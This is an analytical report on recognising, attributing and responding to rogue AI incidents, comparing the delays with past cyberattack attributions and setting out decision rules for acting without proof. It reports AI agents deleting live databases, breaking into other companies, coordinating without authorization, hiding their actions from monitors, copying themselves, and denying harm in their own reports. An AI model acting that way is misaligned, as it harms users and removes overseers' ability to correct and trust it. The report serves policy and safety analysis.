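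In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to a report on the incident, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live website. In a reconstruction, running a routine software test wipes the live records, while in the control the same test uses a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

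The effect of a hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

The experimenters decide which version each agent gets, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the hazard, provided the versions are otherwise the same. Software checks the final state of the system to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agents' own reports, which can be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

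Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Agents based on five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of control runs. The researchers eventually reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of the replications.

In the 89 percent figure, a replication counts as reproduced even if only one run caused harm, and some succeeded only when the researchers used older or weaker models or revised the setup. In the main runs with the five current models, 57 of the 108 (53 percent) produced any harm, and only 32 (about 30 percent) showed a statistically significant difference from the control.

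Rebuilding an incident experimentally can show that a hazard could cause the reported harm, but it can't prove that the hazard caused the original incident. A different fault might have had the same result, and the public report may omit important details. When another AI system independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the harm recurred in both versions or in neither for only six of them.

The researchers rebuilt only the first step of the Hugging Face case, in which agents began to use a shared message board. They ran 70 agents and gave half of them tasks they couldn't finish. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of those 35 asked for help on it. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. This is good evidence that an ordinary design choice can start unauthorized coordination. It is much weaker evidence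 about why OpenAI's agents went on to attack a company, because the experiment used a different model and did not include the attack.

Of the 72 incidents in the researchers' collection that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In most of them, an agent doing its task missed an ordinary hazard or was able to do something that should have needed a person's approval. These agents were not rogue in the strict sense. An investigator can't use the figure to estimate how likely misuse is, because the researchers excluded cases in which an agent's owner was malicious. The figure could be the same even if people directed nearly all the intrusions that AI agents carry out.

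A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while most of the harm remained with a neutral note of the same length. Many of these agents probably caused harm because they didn't recognize the danger. But in 42 of 208 harmful runs that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had seen the hazard, and none of the researchers' changes made it much less likely to go ahead. Those cases look more like the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

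### Blaming AI for ordinary failures

People can also blame a rogue AI when there is none. Wang and colleagues found a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

A more serious example came between November 11 and 17, 2026, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, 2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

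Several outages in one week can look coordinated when they aren't. Suppose that large American organizations together suffer an average of one outage a week, at random and independently. Any given week would then have about a 0.4 percent chance of five or more outages, but a year would have about a 17 percent chance of including at least one such week. The true rate is unknown, so this example shows only that a cluster by itself is weak evidence of a common cause.

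The lack of evidence for a link doesn't prove there was none, especially so soon after the events. But an ordinary explanation for each failure would make a hidden attacker less likely, and investigators can look for those explanations one at a time. They would have more reason to suspect a rogue AI if they found the same unexplained account or program at several of the organizations.

The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. By that account, AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages, but no AI attacked the agency or acted outside human control.

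## How long governments took to name the culprit in past attacks

If a rogue AI shut down hospitals or ports, governments would probably begin by asking which foreign state was behind it, as they do after any large cyberattack. In five well-known attacks since 2014, the US government took between 25 days and more than two and a half years to publicly name the culprit. But in four of the five, officials had at least a tentative answer within about a month.

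The table shows the time from the day an event became public to the US government's first formal accusation. In the two biological cases, people first had to work out whether anyone had caused the event.

| Case | Became public | Earlier answer | Formal US accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | None known | December 19, 2014: North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | Early June 2017, private | December 18, 2017: North Korea | 220 days |
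| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | November 2017, private | February 15, 2018: Russia | 233 days |
| Winter Olympics | February 9, 2018 | By February 24, 2018, private | October 19, 2020: Russia | 983 days |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | January 5, 2021, public but tentative | April 15, 2021: Russia | 123 days |
| Anthrax letters | October 4, 2001 | August 2002, the wrong man | August 6, 2008: Bruce Ivins | 6 years, 10 months |
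| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | Several, in conflict | No agreed answer | Almost 7 years so far |

Governments took a median of 220 days to name the culprit in the five cyberattacks. All five are famous, and the sample leaves out attacks that nobody ever explained, so the typical delay for large attacks is probably longer.

### Private confidence and public naming

WannaCry is the clearest example of a government reaching a private conclusion well before making a public accusation. The program spread by itself to some 150 countries, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. About four weeks after it appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded with "moderate confidence" that North Korea's spy agency was behind it, according to the Concord Monitor (2017). The NSA did not publish this assessment, and the public learned of it only from unnamed officials. The Washington Times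 (2017) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also linked the attack to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group associated with North Korea. British officials publicly accused North Korea in October, and the United States did so in December, 31 weeks after WannaCry appeared.

The other 27 weeks may have been useful. At a White House (2017) briefing, the president's homeland security adviser, Thomas Bossert, denied that the government had been slow. He said officials had gone through a lot of classified material, and that a wrong accusation would have done more damage than a quick one would have done good. The accusation had also become more serious. In June the NSA suspected hackers sponsored by a spy agency, but by December the government had intelligence pointing to an order from Kim Jong Un, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*.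 Moderate confidence is a weak basis for accusing a head of state, even if it may be enough to warn hospitals.

NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, followed a similar course. About 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to a security company cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days. The Washington Post later reported that in November the CIA had reached the same conclusion with high confidence. Britain and the United States accused Russia within hours of each other the following February, and the Australian Government (2018) joined them a day later, after consulting both. Such coordination probably took up part of the three months after the CIA's assessment.

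In the SolarWinds case, politicians publicly disagreed about the culprit before the agencies had finished investigating. Five days after the intrusion became known, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia was pretty clearly responsible. The next day, President Trump suggested that it might have been China. On January 5, 2021, US agencies jointly called the intruders "likely Russian in origin". In April, a new administration formally accused Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions the same day.

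Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treats the decision to accuse an attacker publicly as separate from identifying one. States have become better at identifying attackers, though the work is still tedious, so they more often have to decide what to do once they know who was responsible. Edwards (2017) models this decision as a game in which the victim's best choice depends on what it knows, how vulnerable the attacker is and what each side believes about the other. Under some conditions, the victim does best to tolerate the attack, so a government may stay silent even when it knows who attacked it.

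Recognizing a rogue AI doesn't require a public statement, so the better comparison is how long governments took to identify the culprit privately. By that measure, these cases suggest a delay of about one month rather than seven. That estimate may be too optimistic, because early assessments that turned out to be wrong are less likely to have become public. And when a government keeps its answer private, other victims have to keep investigating on their own.

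### Why the answer depends on what is at stake

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) explains why governments can know a lot about an attack and still hesitate over who did it. It divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators work out how the attack happened. At the operational level, they combine the technical evidence with other information to form competing explanations of what the operation was and what kind of attacker ran it. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts judge who was responsible, why they did it, and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to increase from one level to the next, because computer code rarely reveals a motive.

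A programmer found a way to halt WannaCry on its first day, but people still disagreed about its purpose months later. In June, analysts thought it was a botched attempt to raise money, since the hackers had collected $140,000 but had not been able to cash it in. In December, Bossert thought the aim was havoc. Jake Williams, a security expert who had studied the code, was convinced it had got loose by accident during testing. The government could name the culprit without settling the motive, which was also the harder question for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

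Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends partly on how much a government cares. Damage largely determines how many people work on a case, and an intrusion that does no obvious harm may never get a full investigation. In the Sony case, hackers had wrecked a film studio's computers and published its emails, but according to the Concord Monitor, the deciding factor for President Obama was their threat to do more damage unless the studio withdrew a comedy about Kim Jong Un. A rogue AI that avoided doing damage would give a government little reason to look for it.

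The quality of the answer also depends on what Rid and Buchanan call aperture, the range of sources that investigators can use besides the attacked computers. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence officers then added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to Russia with reasonable certainty.

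The U.S. government probably took only 25 days to blame North Korea for the Sony attack because it had intelligence from outside the investigation. *Sony Hacking* (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014) described the FBI's official statement as rare. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI cited code that resembled earlier North Korean programs, internet addresses that North Korea had used before, and similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. It withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources, and some outside experts were unconvinced. A month later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, years before the attack.

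### Planted clues

The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shows how an intruder can exploit investigators' habit of looking for familiar features. During the opening ceremony, a destructive program disabled the organizers' website and Wi-Fi. Security companies found resemblances to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The strongest clue was a hidden block of data recording the tools used to build the program. It exactly matched the block in an older program by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the block didn't fit the rest of the code. Someone had copied it from the older program to make North Korea look responsible.

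Kaspersky published this finding about a month after the attack. By then The Washington Post had already reported that American officials blamed Russian military intelligence, which had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The planted clue apparently misled the US government for two weeks at most, if at all. It had more effect on outsiders, who had only the code to examine. The formal accusation did not come until October 2020, when the Justice Department charged six Russian officers over this attack, NotPetya and others.

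Many of the clues investigators use are easy to fake. Rid and Buchanan mention an American indictment of Chinese officers whose servers were inactive at lunchtime, at night and on weekends, which matched office hours in Shanghai. They also describe a spying program that contained Spanish slang. Anyone could keep those hours or look up the slang, but investigators still use such clues to support a conclusion they have reached in other ways.

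Even occasional forgery makes a clue much weaker evidence. Suppose a feature appears in 80 percent of one group's attacks and, by chance, in 1 percent of everyone else's. If investigators start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that this group is responsible, finding the feature raises that to about 90 percent. But if one in ten of the other attackers plants the feature deliberately, it appears in about 11 percent of their attacks, and finding it raises the chance to only about 45 percent.

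An AI could unintentionally leave clues that point to a known hacking group. A model that has learned from published reports about such groups might reuse their code or methods because they work. Since July 2026, a state trying to avoid blame has also had the option of making its attack look like the work of runaway agents, for instance by leaving an AI company's name in the code. The company could check its logs and deny involvement, but its accusers might not believe the denial.

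### A wrong suspect and an unsettled origin

When someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in 2001, US officials did not at first recognize that there had been an attack. On October 4, officials announced that a newspaper photo editor in Florida had inhaled anthrax. The US health secretary called it an isolated case and mentioned that the man had recently drunk from a stream. The letters killed five people. The notes inside praised Allah and carried the date of the September 11 attacks, so suspicion first fell on Islamist terrorists.

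In August 2002, the US attorney general called Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at an Army laboratory, a "person of interest" in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Hatfill was innocent, and the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million in 2008. Weeks later, it named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the same laboratory, had just killed himself, so the case against him never went to trial. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

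Ivins was one of the few people who knew enough about the anthrax to help the FBI analyse it, and he did so early in the investigation, before he became the suspect. Investigators of a rogue AI would have a similar problem, because the people who understand a model best work for the company that built it.

It is still in dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts convened by the World Health Organization judged that the weight of the evidence pointed to animals. But China has not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories (WHO, 2025). The panel considers the question open until more data arrives.

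Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study the origins of COVID-19 are much less divided than American intelligence agencies. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey put the chance that the first cases would cluster around an animal market by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. However, Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* points out that nobody has confirmed which animal passed the virus on or ruled out a laboratory escape.

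The official US position on the origin of COVID-19 has changed more than the evidence has. In March 2023, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory accident while four other agencies favoured natural transmission, according to ThePrint. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence and no new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. By June 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was treating the laboratory origin as fact in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused former health official Anthony Fauci of helping to suppress it.

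The argument was still going on in late 2026. On November 18, the director of the National Institutes of Health demanded an investigation into who had written an influential 2020 paper arguing for a natural origin. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) replied that nobody has refuted the paper's main conclusion.

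The question got a great deal of attention because the political stakes were high, but the records were still missing. A similar dispute could follow an AI disaster if the only useful logs belonged to a company or a government that refused to release them. Investigators could probably settle more with logs than with virus samples, since logs may record every step an agent took, but only if someone preserved them and outsiders trusted them.

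### What would be different with an AI

Governments identified the culprits in these cyberattacks largely by connecting the attacks with earlier ones. The FBI linked the Sony attack to older North Korean programs, and Bossert said that in the WannaCry case the government relied on links to known North Korean tools, methods and infrastructure. The first serious attack by a rogue AI would have no such history. The second might be easier to identify, just as the agents on the German wiki gave researchers a way to explain the attack on RubyGems.

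Bossert described the two hardest problems in attribution as finding out who is at the keyboard and on whose behalf. A rogue AI would be acting on nobody's behalf, which is hard to prove. Investigators can intercept a spy's orders, but no intercept can show that nobody gave any. If they searched for a sponsor and found none, the sponsor might just be well hidden. Rid and Buchanan warn that prejudice affects such judgements. In their invented example, Saudi investigators discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, on thin evidence, that Iran was behind them. American officials who found an unexplained attack on a power grid might similarly assume that Russia or China was responsible. The accused government would deny it, but guilty governments also deny such things, so officials would have little reason to believe a true denial.

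A rogue AI would also have no known motive, and perhaps no human contacts whom spies could recruit or whose messages they could intercept. Intelligence agencies, the government's main advantage in the Sony case, might therefore contribute much less. Rid and Buchanan wrote in 2014 that only states could attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. When an AI agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer may have better evidence than any spy agency.

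The best reason to expect a faster answer than in the past is that a developer may be able to find and report what its own system did. After the attack on Hugging Face, two companies took nine days to establish whose agents were responsible, without being told by an intelligence agency. But a developer may miss the activity or not report it. In the RubyGems case, the public answer took 123 days, as long as the formal accusation took in the SolarWinds case. A company facing lawsuits may have as many reasons to delay as a government that fears a diplomatic crisis. Without logs of an escaped copy, a developer could at best recognize it by its style.

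Even an honest developer and a confident government might delay an announcement, because attackers react to publicity. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of the program with the Spanish slang dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. After Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for nearly 160. A rogue AI that followed the news could change its methods or move its copies much faster than these groups reacted. A government that had recognized a rogue AI might therefore say nothing while it searched for the remaining copies, and the announcement date would then overstate how long recognition took.

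## Deciding to act on a suspected rogue AI

Leaders may have to respond to a suspected rogue AI before anyone can prove that one exists. In most of the cyberattacks above, officials needed up to about a month for even a tentative answer, and an AI that was copying itself could become much harder to stop in that time. But a mistaken response could also do great harm, for example by shutting down hospital computers or starting a conflict with another country.

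### Why leaders hesitate

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise on rogue AI agents shows why leaders would want to know who is responsible for an attack before acting. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who carried it out. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

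Participants favoured incompatible responses to the different suspects. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, and would have moved to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, ideally including China, and wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. If the United States wrongly blamed China, it would antagonize the country whose help it needed most.

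Participants also worried about the side effects of a shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk and doubted that the government could shut down robots and infrastructure on a large scale.

Responsibility for AI is divided among agencies, and Congress has not agreed on which should lead. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Another would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). IST describes a third that would involve the Department of Energy in evaluating loss of control.

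Developers would have better evidence than any of these agencies. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. If a government had asked OpenAI about its agents on June 27, OpenAI might have told it only that the on-call staff judged that the test could continue.

Real officials would probably find the decision harder than RAND's participants did. The participants had reason to suspect an AI because they knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and the organizers told them the answer after a week.

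### A rule for acting without proof

Leaders can decide whether to act without first settling who is responsible. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI is at work, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. They should act when

p × L × r > C

Suppose a shutdown causes a loss of 1 unit, a rogue AI would cause a loss of 100 units, and a prompt shutdown would prevent half of those 100. Acting is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the AI is rogue, is above 1 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 2 percent. If leaders wait until a shutdown would prevent only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (100 × 0.2), or 5 percent.

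A delay can therefore weaken the case for acting even while the evidence gets stronger. Leaders should shut the system down if investigators initially put the probability that it is rogue at 3 percent, but not if the estimate has risen to 4 percent by the time a shutdown would prevent only a fifth of the loss.

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. A company that paid the full cost of stopping its tests but suffered only a tenth of the loss would have a threshold of 20 percent instead of 2 percent. It could wait much longer than the public would want, even if it weighed its own costs and losses correctly.

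### What waiting buys and what it loses

Waiting gives investigators time to find out whether the suspicion is right. Suppose the AI is rogue with probability p and would cause 100 units of loss if nobody stopped it. A week's work would settle the question for certain, but would reduce the preventable share of that loss from a half to a fifth. Shutting the AI down now loses 1 unit whether or not it is rogue, plus 50 units if it is, so the expected loss is 1 + 50p. Leaders who wait lose nothing if the alarm is false. If the AI is rogue, they lose 1 unit from the shutdown and 80 from the harm it causes, so the expected loss from waiting is 81p.

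Acting now is better than waiting if p is above 1/31, or about 3.2 percent. If p is between 2 and 3.2 percent, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting for the investigation's result is best. This calculation favors waiting because it assumes the investigation will produce certainty in a week, which few do.

If the share of harm that leaders could still prevent didn't fall over time, they should always wait for an answer that was certain to come. How fast it falls is therefore crucial, but nobody has measured this. It may fall slowly for an agent confined to a test that will end anyway, and very quickly for an AI that has begun to copy itself to other people's computers.

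### Cheap steps need less proof

Leaders have options between doing nothing and ordering a general shutdown. The figures below for harms and benefits are invented and again assume a possible loss of 100 units, but they show how much the necessary proof can vary.

| Step | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and ask AI providers to search theirs | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% |
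| Isolate one data centre | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Shut down power and communications across a region | 30 | 60% | 50% |

In the earlier example of intrusions by AI agents, one strong clue raised the chance that no human was in charge to 9 percent. A 9 percent chance would justify the first two steps but not the third.

People need even less proof to take a step they can reverse, because a false alarm does less harm. If isolating the data centre for a full week does 1 unit of harm, but investigators would clear the AI of suspicion within a day, a false alarm does only about 0.14 units. The threshold for acting then falls from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent.

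RAND's participants looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" is too strong a term for isolating a data centre, which would hurt its customers, but doing so wouldn't provoke China or warn off a possible ally.

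OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts is similar in that uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June it let the test continue.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to set rules for escalating problems and practise them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and authority unanswered.

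Without a threshold for acting, leaders can lose time even when they know the cause. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

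This was misuse, and the officials knew which model was involved. They still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which may have been biased. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

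The facts were less clear in the first exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). *Responding to the Unknown* (IST, 2025) describes a symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025, where participants played foreign governments and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

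IST ran another exercise in June 2025, also about a time-sensitive loss of control at an AI company. IST concluded from the two exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI systems can do. None of these exercises can show how long real leaders would take, because the organizers decided when each piece of information arrived.

### Testing the warning levels before attribution

IST's warning levels are meant to supply the missing thresholds. They are based on seven kinds of sign: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual loss of alignment.

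| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
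| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Every level above 0 assumes people already know an AI is responsible. Applying the scale to what people knew at the time of several incidents shows how much this assumption matters.

| Case | What people knew | Level they could have assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Someone or something was using an engineer's account | None |
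| RubyGems, May 2026 | Thousands of accounts were involved in an attack | None |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Its test agents were using a server to reach other systems | Probably 1 |
| Hugging Face, July 16 | An AI agent had broken in, but not whose it was or whether a person had sent it | Unclear |
| RAND's exercise, first round | An unknown attacker had killed 26 people | None |
| RAND's exercise, second round | Uncontrolled AI agents were spreading worldwide | 5 |

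In RAND's scenario, the scale would give no warning for a week and then go straight to an emergency. The levels could still help an AI company judge its own models, because the company usually knows that an AI is involved. For an attack by an unknown intruder, a government would do better to start with a scale based on damage. The United States has one for cyber incidents, which IST mentions as a template. Officials could use it to decide how urgently to respond, and separately estimate the probability that an AI is responsible.

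The levels are also hard to apply after attribution. On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at level 2 because they had affected real systems and all involved unauthorized acquisition of resources. But it also found deception and manipulation in the AISI case, bringing that case's signs to three. Two signs in the same system seem to be enough for level 3. Three signs are among the conditions for level 4, though it isn't clear whether a case must meet every condition, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

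IST warns that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use, so a disagreement over whether to assign level 2 or level 4 matters. The disagreement could also delay action, because officials who want to wait can defend the lower rating.

### Matching the response to the threat

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme for catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. It divides these by cause into adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control for other reasons, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. It then matches responses to three classes of severity.

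| Class | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off switches, closed environments, human checks |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

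The accident responses are automatic measures that people set up in advance and operators can reset quickly, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Against an adversarial AI, officials would escalate step by step, with approval from a higher level each time, and would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

After OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, the agents quickly got back onto the internet, which shows the danger of resetting too soon. A more capable AI might leave copies of itself elsewhere and wait for the restrictions to end.

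Leaders need to know the cause to choose between the two kinds of response, and Anthropic took about 47 days to classify its own incidents as misalignment. But the class 0 responses are similar for both causes, so leaders can isolate the suspected system and watch it more closely while investigators work. They can assume the worse cause when deciding whether to reconnect it.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the scheme, but argues that the response should be effective even when both work poorly. This is plausible for class 0 but much less so for class 2, which Gruetzemacher says requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may be unable to get that confidence quickly.

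### The political response after July 21

Politicians responded quickly after OpenAI admitted on July 21, 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. By August 6, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records.

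The bill took more than two days to write, however. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, before either company told the public about the attack. The admission gave the sponsors an example for a bill they had already prepared.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their systems, and to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include an AI interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response. A company that violated the order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

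The department could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and it would have to address the order to the company responsible. The decision rule above would sometimes favor acting before the department knows whether there has been an incident or which company is responsible. The bill also calls for the department to consider requiring gradual safeguards that apply once there is evidence of a credible risk, but these too depend on knowing which company's AI is involved. An order to a developer would also not stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

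The bill might not have applied even to the case its sponsors cite. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill generally excludes behaviour during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Lawyers could dispute whether the test still counted as structured after the agents broke into another company.

Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year. By early December it had apparently not come to a vote. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

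After a summit in September, the US government announced a limited agreement with China to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). RAND's participants had wanted such a channel. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). It isn't publicly clear whether the channel is working yet.

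*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments should prepare international tools in advance because improvising them would probably take too long. A new channel between governments would be most useful before anyone knew who was responsible, but a government that used it to deny responsibility might look guilty.

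On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do, and prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
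3. An external auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." News accounts mention neither a duty to report a suspected rogue AI to the government nor a threshold for shutting one down.

On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines has passed.

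An auditor could shorten the recognition delay by checking how staff handle alerts. An auditor who had reviewed OpenAI's June 27 alert might have told senior managers what the on-call staff had found. But this would happen about five months after the admission, and only at companies that know which AI systems to examine.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Use if nobody knew whose AI was responsible |
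|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, not law | Little, because an order needs a known company |
| US–China incident channel | Announced in September | Possibly large, if both sides trusted it |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Indirect, if companies check their own models |
| External auditors | Due by December 31 | Indirect, for the same reason |

This record is little evidence of how politicians would respond to a rogue AI that no company had admitted to. OpenAI told them whose agents had attacked, that no person had ordered it and that the agents had been stopped, so they could debate new rules without deciding whether an emergency was still going on. The attack on RubyGems is a better guide to a case without an admission. Nobody publicly linked it to AI until September, so for four months politicians had no reason to treat it as an AI incident.

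Political leaders may also doubt that a rogue AI is possible. WLRN reports that on September 14 Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A leader with that view would probably need much stronger evidence than an intelligence agency would.

### False alarms and overreach

With a low threshold, most alarms will be false. If leaders act every time the probability is 2 percent, they will be wrong 49 times out of 50 on average. In the example above, 50 shutdowns cause 50 units of loss and the one that is justified prevents a loss of 50, so leaders only break even. There is also a 36 percent chance that all 50 alarms are false (0.98⁵⁰). Leaders could then have followed the rule perfectly without preventing any loss, and voters or shareholders might reasonably lose patience.

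If each false alarm does another unit of damage by eroding trust and making people less willing to cooperate next time, the threshold for acting rises from 2 to about 3.9 percent. The cluster of outages in November 2026 would have been easy to mistake for an attack. There was no evidence that an attacker was involved, and a government that had responded by disconnecting more systems would have made the disruption worse.

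The most drastic measures could do as much harm as the threat. Gruetzemacher expects class 2 shutdowns to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for them because of the harm a false positive would cause.

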